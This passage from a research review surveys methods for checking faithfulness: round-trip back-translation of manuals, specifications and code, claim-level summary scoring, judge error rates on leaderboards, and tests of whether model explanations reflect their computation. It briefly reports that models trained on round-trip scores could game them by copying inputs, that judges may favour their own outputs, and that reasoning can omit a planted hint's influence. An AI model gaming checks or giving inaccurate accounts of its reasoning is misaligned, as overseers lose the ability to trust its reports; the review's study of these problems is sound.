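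Even with the standard model, a reviewer would have to check many sentences that had no error. The rules flagged 24% of its back-translations of unaltered text. If 5% of sentences contained errors like the planted ones and the other figures stayed the same, only about 16% of the flagged sentences would be wrong. Some flags on unaltered text may have marked real differences between the manuals, in which case the share would be higher than 16%.

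The trained checker flagged only 3% of unaltered text, but its results on planted errors overstate how well it works on real translations. Of 20 sampled warnings about real Finnish translations, only one concerned an actual difference in meaning. The checker also did badly on unfamiliar changes, and never flagged a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N". A simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted number or unit error, though it also flagged harmless changes such as a different thousands separator.

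### What users do with a back-translation

The person checking a translation often can't read it. Oksanen's review of user studies includes one by Mehandru and colleagues (2023), in which physicians judged machine translations of discharge instructions. The physicians caught a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often with a back-translation than with an automatic quality score.

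In a study by Ki and colleagues (2025), monolingual English speakers decided whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share, with one of four kinds of help or none. Back-translation improved their decisions the most and led to the least over-reliance, at 7.2%, compared with 13.3% when a language model explained the translation's errors.

Zouhar and colleagues (2021) obtained a less encouraging result with 52 users. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident but didn't improve their translations. The results may differ because the tasks did. A back-translation can help people reject a bad translation, but it doesn't show them how to write a better one in a language they can't read.

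Greater confidence is a problem when the back-translation hides an error. In a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsily worded ones. A repaired back-translation is fluent and matches the original, so a reader has no reason to doubt it.

According to Oksanen, these user studies all used general translation systems with no special training on the documents. The studies' results may therefore not apply to a company that trains a model on its own manuals and uses it to translate in both directions. Such a company could use a general model for the back-translation and compare numbers and units with a separate program. Someone who reads both languages would still have to check the safety instructions, including those that come back unchanged.

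## Do round trips work for code and formal statements?

Formal languages allow an external check that ordinary translation doesn't. A specification written in a formal language describes precisely what a piece of code must do, and a verifier, a program that checks proofs, can confirm that the code meets it for every possible input. But the verifier compares the code only with the specification, so it can't detect a specification that differs from what the user wanted.

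Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a user who wants to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Code that always returns an empty list passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Formal mathematics has the same problem. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that translated an exam problem into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The task was to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, but the model included that conclusion among the assumptions. This made the Lean statement easy to prove, but proving it did not solve the exam problem.

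Resampling won't reveal such a mistake if the model repeats it in every sample. Amster and colleagues cite a study by Bursuc and colleagues, who checked the specifications in their own benchmark by hand. They found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the task.

### How claimcheck works

The tool claimcheck translates the specification back into English, using two model calls:

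1. The first model reads the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees, without seeing the user's requirement.
2. The second model compares this description with the requirement, decides whether they guarantee the same thing, and names any difference. It doesn't see the specification.

In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The specification, written in the language Dafny, contains the line `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`. The first model correctly described `c` as everything in `a` except the last element. The second model then reported that the specification removes an element from the wrong end.

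If the first model saw the requirement, it might describe what it expected the specification to guarantee, much as Oksanen's trained back-translator restored "must" where the translation had "should". But hiding the requirement doesn't remove every hint. The specification in this example still included the name `remove_front`.

### Testing the checker

Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 items, each pairing an English requirement with a formal text. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from textbook programs. The rest are theorem statements from a mathematics competition, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

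The researchers created mismatches by altering correct pairs. Some alterations negated a theorem, changed a number, or replaced "for all" with "there exists". All 182 mismatched Dafny items still passed verification.

The researchers rewrote some formal texts in ways that preserved their meaning, such as adding "and true" or a double negation, so that a judge could not score perfectly by rejecting anything that looked edited without comparing meanings. Software proved that each rewritten Dafny and Lean text was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules that are valid for any statement. These rewritten texts make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful items, so a judge that rejected every edited item would accept only 45% of the faithful items.

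The score is macro recall, the average of the share of faithful items accepted and the share of mismatched items rejected, so guessing gives 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. For comparison, Sonnet also judged each requirement and formal text together in a single call. A second version of that call included the claimcheck judge's list of harmless rewrites and common errors.

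| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The list accounts for about 3 to 5 points of the improvement over a plain single call, and the round trip adds another 4 to 6.

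Most of the gain from claimcheck's round trip comes from fewer false alarms, and on Lean it missed more errors than the single call with the list. Claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the mismatched Lean items, compared with 95.9% for the single call. Judging from the macro recall figures, it wrongly rejected about 13% of the faithful items, compared with about 30% for the single call.

If 100 of 1,000 Lean statements were wrong and these rates held, the single call would flag about 362 statements and miss 4 wrong ones, while claimcheck would flag about 201 and miss 12. Someone with little time for review might prefer claimcheck, but someone who needs to catch as many errors as possible might prefer the single call. On Dafny, claimcheck did better on both measures.

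### Where the gain comes from

The researchers also changed one part of the tool at a time. When they showed the first model the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is direct evidence that showing a back-translator the intended meaning hides errors.

Showing the formal text to the judge lowered performance by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Removing the description from that version lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0 points. To check whether the list of harmless rewrites revealed the answers, the researchers removed some of the rules they had used to make the controls. This changed macro recall by at most 0.8 points.

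The benefit depended on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the round trip scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher than a plain single call, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 6.2 to 27.5 points higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call. Its round-trip scores were within a point of its single-call scores with the list, and slightly lower on Lean and Dafny. These tests used the version in which the judge also sees the formal text. That version did worse than the standard one with Sonnet, so the standard version might still help Gemini a little.

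The benchmark may also be too easy to show how much the method can help strong judges. Negated theorems, the easiest mismatches to notice, make up 92% of the mismatched items in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. All the texts are short enough to read at once. A long specification with one missing condition could be harder to judge in a single call, but it could also be harder to describe completely.

### A comparison the round trip lost

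Yu and colleagues had earlier found that a single model call beat the round trip. They tested checkers on Lean statements of problems from China's university entrance exam, including some incorrect statements written by models. Human annotators decided which statements were faithful, and DeepSeek-V3 filled every model role.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
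| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a positive, but its discussion of false positives in the full system implies that a positive is a statement the checker accepts as faithful. On that reading, for every 100 faithful statements in the test, the single call accepted all 100 and 37 unfaithful ones, while the round trip accepted 50 of the faithful statements and about 4 unfaithful ones.

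The choice of measure could therefore explain much of the conflict. Macro recall counts wrong statements that are correctly rejected, but F1 does not. On macro recall, the round trip would have beaten the single call if the test contained fewer than about 66 wrong statements for every 100 faithful ones.

Even so, rejecting half of the faithful statements is much worse than claimcheck's result. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model and may have described the Lean statements less accurately. The exam problems can also have many conditions, and a description that omits one makes a faithful statement look wrong. The claimcheck judge had a list of differences to ignore, and its developers had dropped an earlier instruction to be strict. The errors differed too, since many of claimcheck's came from mechanical edits. Neither study tests these explanations separately.

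LeanScorer, which did best, uses no round trip. One model call splits the problem into its conditions and conclusions. Another compares each with the Lean statement and rates it as a match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. Any major inconsistency reduces the score to zero. In one example, the inconsistency was major because the Lean statement had $s \le t$ where the problem had $s < t$.

Later work supports this approach. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compared LeanScorer with an ordinary judge, both using DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that LeanScorer agreed better with human labels. *FormalRx* (2026) reimplemented the method with DeepSeek-V3 and reports results comparable to the original. But LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements whose conclusion was just "True", which is trivial to prove.

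### Running the regenerated program

For code, the round trip can end with a program instead of English text. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters. They replaced the code with this description, asked the same model to write the missing code, and ran the existing tests on the result.

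For original code $x$, with $N_f$ descriptions $y$ and $N_b$ regenerated versions $\hat{x}$ for each one, the score is

$$\mathrm{RTC}(x)\approx\frac{1}{N_f N_b}\sum_{y}\sum_{\hat{x}}\mathrm{sim}(\hat{x},x)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers usually sampled three descriptions and generated one new version of the code from each.

Running the code avoids some weaknesses of comparing texts. Two programs can look very different but give the same results, or differ only in using `<` instead of `<=` and give different results. A test with the right input catches the second case without a judge, although a faulty or incomplete set of tests can still miss it.

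A program can pass even if the description helped little, because the model can sometimes guess the missing code from its surroundings. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the task with only the comment "TODO: Implement" in place of the description. They call the difference between the two pass rates the forward lift. The table shows some of their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

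| Model | Passes with the model's description | Passes with the generic comment | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |

PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than with the generic comment, so its successful round trips are no evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

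Across seven models, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with ordinary scores for writing code from human descriptions. As with translation, a correlation across models doesn't show how reliable the check is for a single answer.

The result of a round trip also depends on where it starts. If a user asks for a list in ascending order and the model writes code that sorts it in descending order, an accurate description of that code will mention descending order. Code regenerated from the description will also sort in descending order, so the round trip will succeed even though the answer is wrong. Finding this error requires comparing the description with the request, as claimcheck does, or running tests based on the request.

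A method by Amrollahi and colleagues, as Amster and colleagues describe it, has a similar limitation. It translates a law into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the two formal versions agree. The comparison is exact, but if the first translation omits an exception and the later ones are accurate, both formal versions will lack the exception.

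### Chains of reversible edits

Repeating a round trip can expose errors that are too rare to appear in a single one. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models apply a change and then reverse it, up to three times in a row. For text, the changes were translations. For code, one change replaced a multiplication with repeated addition, and the reverse step restored the multiplication. They ran the original and final programs on 20 test inputs and compared the outputs.

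Scores for code after three round trips ranged from 60.4 for Llama 3.1 8B to 85.1 for Qwen2.5 32B, where 100 would mean identical outputs. Longer chains usually scored lower, but Llama 3.1 70B scored higher after three round trips than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may have repaired bugs from earlier steps, in which case the final score does not reflect errors that a user would have encountered in those steps. They also compared the programs' outputs using a general measure of text similarity, which loses some of the precision that running code provides.

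In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) applied round trips to documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. In one task, a model split a ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merged them back into one file in date order. Ten such round trips in a row required 20 interactions.

The researchers wrote a program for each field that extracts a document's content and scores how much of it has survived, rather than comparing wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing the amount to 800 grams lowers the score sharply. General similarity measures, including ratings by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores.

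The last column of the table shows the share of sequences in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Sequences with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three leading models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Large drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many other round trips were nearly perfect, so a successful trial on one document is weak evidence that the next edit will be safe. Python code was the exception, with 17 of 19 models preserving it almost completely. Models did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 for those of about 10,000.

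Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, though the tools were basic. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and scores had risen quickly between generations, so current models may lose less.

A round trip can't test an edit meant to discard information, such as a summary, because nobody can reconstruct the original from the result. It can also give a perfect score to a model that returns the ledger unchanged both times, or to one that copies the original code into its description. Laban and colleagues checked for such shortcuts, and warn that training a model on round-trip scores could encourage them.

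### When a match proves nothing

A model can also make two mistakes that cancel out. One of the ledger tasks was to convert the amounts to euros and back. If a model uses the same wrong exchange rate in both directions, the original amounts return and the round trip doesn't reveal the error.

The general case is easy to state. Let $f$ translate a sentence $x$ into a formula and $g$ translate it back, so that $g(f(x))=x$. Let $\pi$ be any reversible change to formulas, such as swapping every "and" with "or". If a model applies $\pi$ after translating and reverses it before translating back, then

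$$g(\pi^{-1}(\pi(f(x))))=g(f(x))=x$$

The round trip recovers every sentence perfectly, although many of the formulas are wrong. This shows only that each formula contains enough information for this back-translator to recover the sentence. An independent back-translator that interprets the symbols correctly would reveal the errors.

*VeriTrans* (Liu, Srivastva and colleagues, 2026) translates English requirements into logic and back, using GPT-4o-mini, and accepts a formula if the two English texts are at least 75% similar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this round trip "does not test semantic equivalence" between a requirement and a formula. The similarity measure, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare words and in its usual form ignores word order, so it would count "If the valve is open, the pump runs" and "If the pump runs, the valve is open" as identical, though they have different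 meanings.

On 2,100 test items, similarity was still related to whether a formula was equivalent to the reference formula. The reported share of equivalent formulas was 98.3% when similarity was at least 90%, and 54.1% when it was below 70%. But filtering by similarity didn't improve the system's final answers about whether all the conditions in a requirement can be true together. The system got 94.5% of these answers right overall and 94.2% right among the 68% of items that passed the filter, so it must have got about 95% of the rejected items right.

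These results are hard to reconcile. Equivalent formulas give the same final answer. About 97% of the formulas with a similarity of 80% or more were reportedly equivalent, so at least that share of the answers should have been right. But accuracy stayed at about 94% as the threshold rose. Liu and colleagues may have used a looser definition of equivalence. They also warn that a formula with low similarity isn't necessarily wrong, because the original sentence may be ambiguous or the back-translation may lose information.

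## How is faithfulness to a source evaluated?

Researchers check whether the source supports each claim in a summary. They check in this direction only, because a round-trip check doesn't work for summaries.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Take this short source:

> The town pool will close for repairs on 3 March. If the new boiler passes inspection, the pool will reopen in June. During the closure, members can swim at the school pool on Sundays.

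Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> The pool will close for repairs on 3 March and reopen in June. Members can swim at the school pool during the closure. The repairs will cost £40,000.

Evaluators usually split the summary into claims, find the source passage that bears on each one, decide whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the decisions into a score.

| Claim | Relevant passage | Decision |
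|---|---|---|
| The pool will close on 3 March | First sentence | Supported |
| The closure is for repairs | First sentence | Supported |
| The pool will reopen in June | Second sentence | Not supported, because reopening depends on the inspection |
| Members can swim at the school pool during the closure | Third sentence | Supported, though only on Sundays |
| The repairs will cost £40,000 | None | Not supported |

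Some benchmarks report the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Others fail the whole summary if a single claim lacks support. A summary with one unsupported claim among twenty scores 95% under the first rule and fails under the second.

The third and fourth claims both leave out a condition. The third omits the inspection, so it is stronger than the source and doesn't follow from it. The fourth does follow, because someone who can swim there on Sundays can swim there during the closure. But a member who turns up on a Tuesday would feel misled, and two careful annotators could label this claim differently.

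Mistakes can enter at every step. If a summary states that the pool closed because the boiler failed, splitting it into "the pool closed" and "the boiler failed" drops the causal claim, which the source may not support even if it supports the other two. In a long document, the search may find a sentence that states a promise but miss the one that limits it.

Claim-by-claim scoring also doesn't detect omissions. A summary that consists only of "The pool will close on 3 March" gets a perfect score, because its one claim is supported. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google, deals with the most obvious cases by using language models to disqualify responses that don't adequately answer the request. For example, it would disqualify a response to a question about the pros and cons of wind energy that calls it renewable and clean, with "some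 challenges too".

Finding less obvious omissions requires a list of what the answer should have contained. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used such lists for questions about images. Human annotators wrote down the essential facts for each question, and a judge checked whether a response covered them and whether it contradicted any known facts. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 60%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 57% and 68%. Counting only contradictions would have put GPT-5 eight points ahead, but when a response had to pass both tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5 44%.

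### Entailment models, question answering and judges

Automatic scorers differ mainly in how they decide whether a passage supports a claim. An entailment model estimates the probability that the claim follows from the source. These models can be very small and fast, but they often read only a sentence or a short chunk of the source at a time, so they can miss support spread over several passages. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes early research which found that models trained on standard entailment datasets did poorly on summaries. Later developers trained their models on examples closer to the task, some of them written by GPT-4.

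A scorer based on question answering turns the summary's claims into questions, answers each from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. The source has no answer to "How much will the repairs cost?", so the comparison reveals the invented figure. But when asked "When will the pool reopen?", a program may extract "June" from both texts and miss the condition. The method also can't find an error that no question asks about. To look for omissions, the scorer can write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary.

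A language model judge reads the source and the whole summary together, so it can follow conditions and combine distant passages. Its weaknesses are harder to predict. It may approve a true claim based on its training data even though the source doesn't mention it. Its decisions also depend heavily on its instructions.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared entailment-type models and judges on four collections of human-labelled summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy (called macro recall in the claimcheck tests), so guessing gives 50%. For the judges, the last column shows the better score from two prompts.

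| Scorer | Parameters | One claim at a time | Whole summary at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Not published | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting the summary helped the two smallest models but not the others. The judges' prompts differed between the two columns, so splitting alone may not explain their lower scores on separate claims. The 7-billion-parameter model came within four points of GPT-4o, and the much smaller HHEM beat some larger judges.

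HHEM was developed by Vectara, which employs several of the researchers. Since 2023, Vectara has used versions of it to rank more than 130 language models by how often their summaries of short articles contain unsupported statements. HHEM has a balanced accuracy of about 66%, so it can easily misjudge a single summary. Tamber and colleagues proposed a second leaderboard that uses a different scorer.

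### When the scorers disagree with people

*FaithBench* (2024) was the hardest of the four collections. It contains summaries of 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models, with unsupported passages marked by people. The articles were chosen because existing detectors often disagreed on them. The detectors were right only about half the time on this material, so they should be more accurate on ordinary summaries.

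The annotators also separated "unwanted" additions from "benign" ones, which are true but absent from the article. They often disagreed about what counted as benign or questionable, so a scorer can't be expected to match their labels closely in those cases.

In FaithJudge, a scorer by Tamber and colleagues, the model judging a summary also sees the other nine summaries of the same article, with their human annotations. With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for its best result without them. It rejected 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted additions and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone.

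The judge accepted 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, a much larger share than the 74 of 396 it accepted in the unwanted group. This may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid false statements, but all 84 fail a strict standard of faithfulness. FaithJudge also works only where people have already annotated summaries of the same article, so it suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not a user with a new document.

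More recent judges have done better on a narrower task. *DocScope* (2026), which tests how models answer questions about long documents, used judges to assess the factual consistency of individual facts. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Qwen3.6-Plus did best, with a kappa of 0.88. The annotators agreed with one another less closely, scoring 0.61 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha. This can happen because combining several people's decisions into the final labels removes some of their individual mistakes.

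A judge that is accurate on single claims can still be inaccurate on whole responses. If it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported claim, there is only a 67% chance that it will accept every claim in a faithful response with 20 claims.

### What a leaderboard score means

The FACTS Grounding benchmark assesses each long response as a whole. Human raters wrote 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the requests include summaries, questions and rewriting. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Each judge's score is the share of responses it accepts as accurate, and the benchmark averages the judges' scores.

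Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each judge model on 402 human-labeled responses, and the results varied widely with the wording. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the unfaithful responses with one prompt and 32% with another, but with the second prompt it also rejected 17% of the faithful ones.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues released a second version with the same requests but new judges, which they tested on 320 labelled responses. The table gives the judges' error rates with their chosen prompts. The rates for the two newer judges are calculated from their published precision and recall.

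| Judge | Version | Faithful responses rejected | Unfaithful responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 11% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 5% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 27% | 32% |

The two versions used different test responses, so the rows don't show whether judges improved. When Cheng and colleagues ran the older judges on the new responses, those judges did worse than the new ones. The new judges still missed a third to a half of the unfaithful responses. A program that accepts every response would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5.

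These error rates compress the scores on the leaderboard. If a share $t$ of a model's responses is faithful, and the judges accept a share $a$ of faithful responses and $b$ of unfaithful ones, the expected score is

$$m=ta+(1-t)b$$

The two new judges average about 0.78 for $a$ and 0.42 for $b$. Before any deduction for evasive answers, a perfectly faithful model would therefore score about 78%, and a model that never gave a faithful response would score about 42%. A real difference of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as a difference of less than 4 points.

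Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in that release, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 69% to 70%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%. The published margins of error, mostly about two points either way, account for the limited number of requests but not for the judges' mistakes. The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that the judges make the same mistakes about every model. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from several companies because models tend to favour their own outputs. The second version has judges only from Google and OpenAI, and the top four models come from those two companies. Favouritism can't fully explain the ranking, however, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% and its o3 only 36.2%.

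### Reading the source or comparing samples?

A scorer that compares each summary with the source can in principle catch an error that a model repeats in every summary, as in the financial summaries that Pawar and colleagues tested. Whether it catches the error depends on how accurately it makes the comparison. Few studies have used the same outputs to test both source-based scorers and checks based on the model's own uncertainty.

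In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, where some of the supplied paragraphs don't contain the answer. They then ran several detectors on the same answers.

| Detector | Reads the source separately? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judge, trained on labelled examples | Yes | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, no extra training | Yes | 0.85 |
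| DeBERTa, a small trained text classifier | Yes | 0.78 |
| Best probe on the model's hidden states | No | 0.78 |
| Combined uncertainty score | No | 0.69 |
| Average entropy over tokens | No | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B judge, no extra training | Yes | 0.64 |

The good judges did much better than the uncertainty scores. But when the small model that wrote the answers was asked to judge them without extra training, it was a worse detector than the average uncertainty of its own tokens. Access to the source added little when the judge was weak. The table doesn't show how resampling compares, because the three uncertainty measures that the researchers report individually each use only one answer.

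Parchiev and colleagues also tried these checks in a system that answers questions from stored records of long conversations. GPT-5.4-mini judged first whether the question could be answered from the retrieved records, and then whether the answer was faithful to them. Accuracy among the answers that reached the user rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%. However, the system declined to answer 35.9% of the questions, so correct answers per 100 questions fell from about 62 to 51.

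Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT have both done poorly on tasks with a source. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per input from four Llama and Qwen models. On news summaries, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.56, and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.59 to 0.70. On RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with supplied texts, semantic entropy had 0.51 to 0.61 and SelfCheckGPT 0.61 to 0.71. In the *SIRIN* experiments, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on three RAGTruth tasks. That suggests that reading the source helps, but the two studies tested different responses and labelled them differently. Experts labelled the responses in *SIRIN*, while GPT-4o-mini labelled those in *OpenHalDet*.

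Cherif tested entailment, judge and sampling methods on the same 600 outputs. The judge's scores were almost the same for every answer and ran slightly in the wrong direction until he reversed them. But most of the questions came without a source document, so his results are only weak evidence about judges that have a source to read.

For some kinds of error, a score based on the model's own uncertainty can work better than one that compares the answer with its source. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested four small and medium-sized models that answered questions from retrieved passages. They had the models insert one unsupported detail, such as a wrong date, into some answers, and matched right and wrong answers by length so that length couldn't reveal the errors. Perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of the tokens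 falls, had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91. The best of three scorers that compare the answer with the passages had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.84, and did worse than perplexity in all eight combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in six of the eight.

Scores like perplexity easily detect planted details, because the passages make a different word more likely. They can do much worse on errors that arise naturally. When Ansari and Agrahari supplied only the top search result, the models often filled the gap from memory, and perplexity's AUROC fell to 0.29 in one combination and 0.20 in another, meaning that unsupported answers were usually more probable than supported ones. Adding a second passage brought both figures back to about 0.75. The 0.20 is a rough estimate because only seven of those 100 answers were supported, but its entire margin of error is below chance.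 On 875 RAGTruth answers with human labels, perplexity's AUROC averaged only 0.58.

These results fit a criticism in *INTRYGUE* (2026) that uncertainty scores don't account for how much the model used the supplied text. A model can be confident because the source is clear or because it remembers something else. One way to tell the difference is to remove parts of the source and see what changes. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) does this for single sentences. If deleting the passage about the boiler makes "The pool will reopen in June" much less probable, the model was relying on that passage. The test doesn't show that the model read the passage correctly, since a misread passage also influences the answer.

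### Explanations and the computation behind them

Language models also write explanations of their answers, and here the "source" is the model's own computation. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer, so it can be unfaithful even if every step in it is correct. For example, a model might write that it found 3! by multiplying 1, 2 and 3 to get 6, when it actually recalled the answer from training.

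Researchers cannot read a model's computation directly, as they can a document, so they have devised indirect tests. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews the main ones, including these four.

| Test | What the researchers do | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Insert words that change the answer | The explanation doesn't mention them |
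| Input built from the explanation | Give the model its own stated reasons as the new input | The answer changes |
| Planted bias | Suggest a wrong answer | The model adopts it without mentioning the suggestion |
| Corrupted reasoning | Insert a mistake into the written reasoning | The final answer stays the same |

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because each one changes some text and compares the outputs without checking whether the explanation matches what happened inside the model. They say the tests instead measure "self-consistency", meaning that a model's answers and explanations fit together when the input changes. This differs from agreement between several samples for one input, but both checks have the same limitation because they use only outputs.

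In their view, a faithful explanation must pass such a test, but passing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Even if different parts of the network produce them, the answer and the explanation could be perfectly consistent. In the factorial example, if the question changes to 4!, the model can recall 24 and explain that it multiplied 1, 2, 3 and 4. The explanation changes along with the answer but is still false, because the model recalled the answer.

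To support the argument, they ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, which earlier studies had not done. The tests gave different verdicts, so they are not interchangeable. The disagreement doesn't prove that none of them detects unfaithfulness, because one explanation could fail in several ways, and different tests would find different failures.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

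Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each token of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It relies on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the tokens that produced it. If $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when it sees only the set of tokens $S$ out of $N$, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

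A token's contribution is the average change in the answer's probability when that token is added, taken over every order in which the tokens can be added. Suppose an input has two tokens, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 with neither token, 0.3 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second and 0.8 with both. The first token adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.4. The second token adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its contribution is 0.3. The two contributions sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

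An input of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so the researchers use a random selection of 41. They calculate how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and CC-SHAP measures how closely the two sets of contributions match. Models trained for chat scored as more self-consistent than the same models without that training. The results neither showed nor ruled out an effect of model size.

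CC-SHAP doesn't require edited inputs and comes somewhat closer to the model's computation, but two different processes can depend on the same tokens. For example, recalling the value of 3! and multiplying it out both depend on the "3" and the "!". Parcalabescu and Frank therefore present CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency and leave measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### Planting a hint

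The planted-bias test uses only outputs, but it shows more clearly than the other tests that something influenced the model's computation. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model chooses A much more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced its computation, because nothing else changed. Researchers can then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If it arrives at A without mentioning it, the reasoning leaves out a real cause of the answer.

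Comparing one answer given with the hint to one given without it is not enough to show that the hint changed the answer, because the answer might have changed by chance. Suppose a model chooses A in 20 of 100 samples without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. If the hint never turns the model away from A, then 20 of those 80 answers would have been A anyway. The reasoning behind a quarter of the A answers could therefore omit the hint and still be accurate.

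Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the bias and, if so, should not be expected to mention it. This objection matters for deciding whether a model is concealing something, but it matters less for faithfulness as they define it, since an account that omits the decisive influence is inaccurate whatever the reason.

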